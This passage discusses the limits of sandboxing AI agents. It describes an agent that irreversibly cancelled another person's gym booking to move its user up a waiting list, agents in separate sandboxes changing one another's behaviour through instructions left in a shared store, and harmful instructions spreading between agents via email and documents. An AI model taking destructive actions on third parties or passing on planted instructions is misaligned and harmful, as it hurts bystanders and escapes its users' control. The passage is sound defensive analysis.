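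A harder problem is that useful agents need access to things outside their sandboxes. Green, quoted by Willison, notes that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes and still changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store. Ordinary personal agents could pass on instructions through email, chat and shared documents, and a harmful instruction might then spread from one agent to the next. This could happen even if every sandbox met its specification, provided the specification allowed the agent to read its owner's messages.

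CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. A sandbox limits only what the agent can reach. People therefore disagree about sandboxing partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. A test agent that can work offline may need little more than strict isolation, as long as somebody verifies the isolation and checks for shared services. OpenAI was able to remove its package service, but its researchers then had to find other ways to supply software.

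Lu and Bengio describe a case, first reported by ABC News, in which an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system let the agent cancel other people's places, and the agent removed the person at the top of the list. The user noticed at once and asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not restore the other person's place. A sandbox that allowed access to the gym's website, which the agent needed to make bookings, would not have prevented this.
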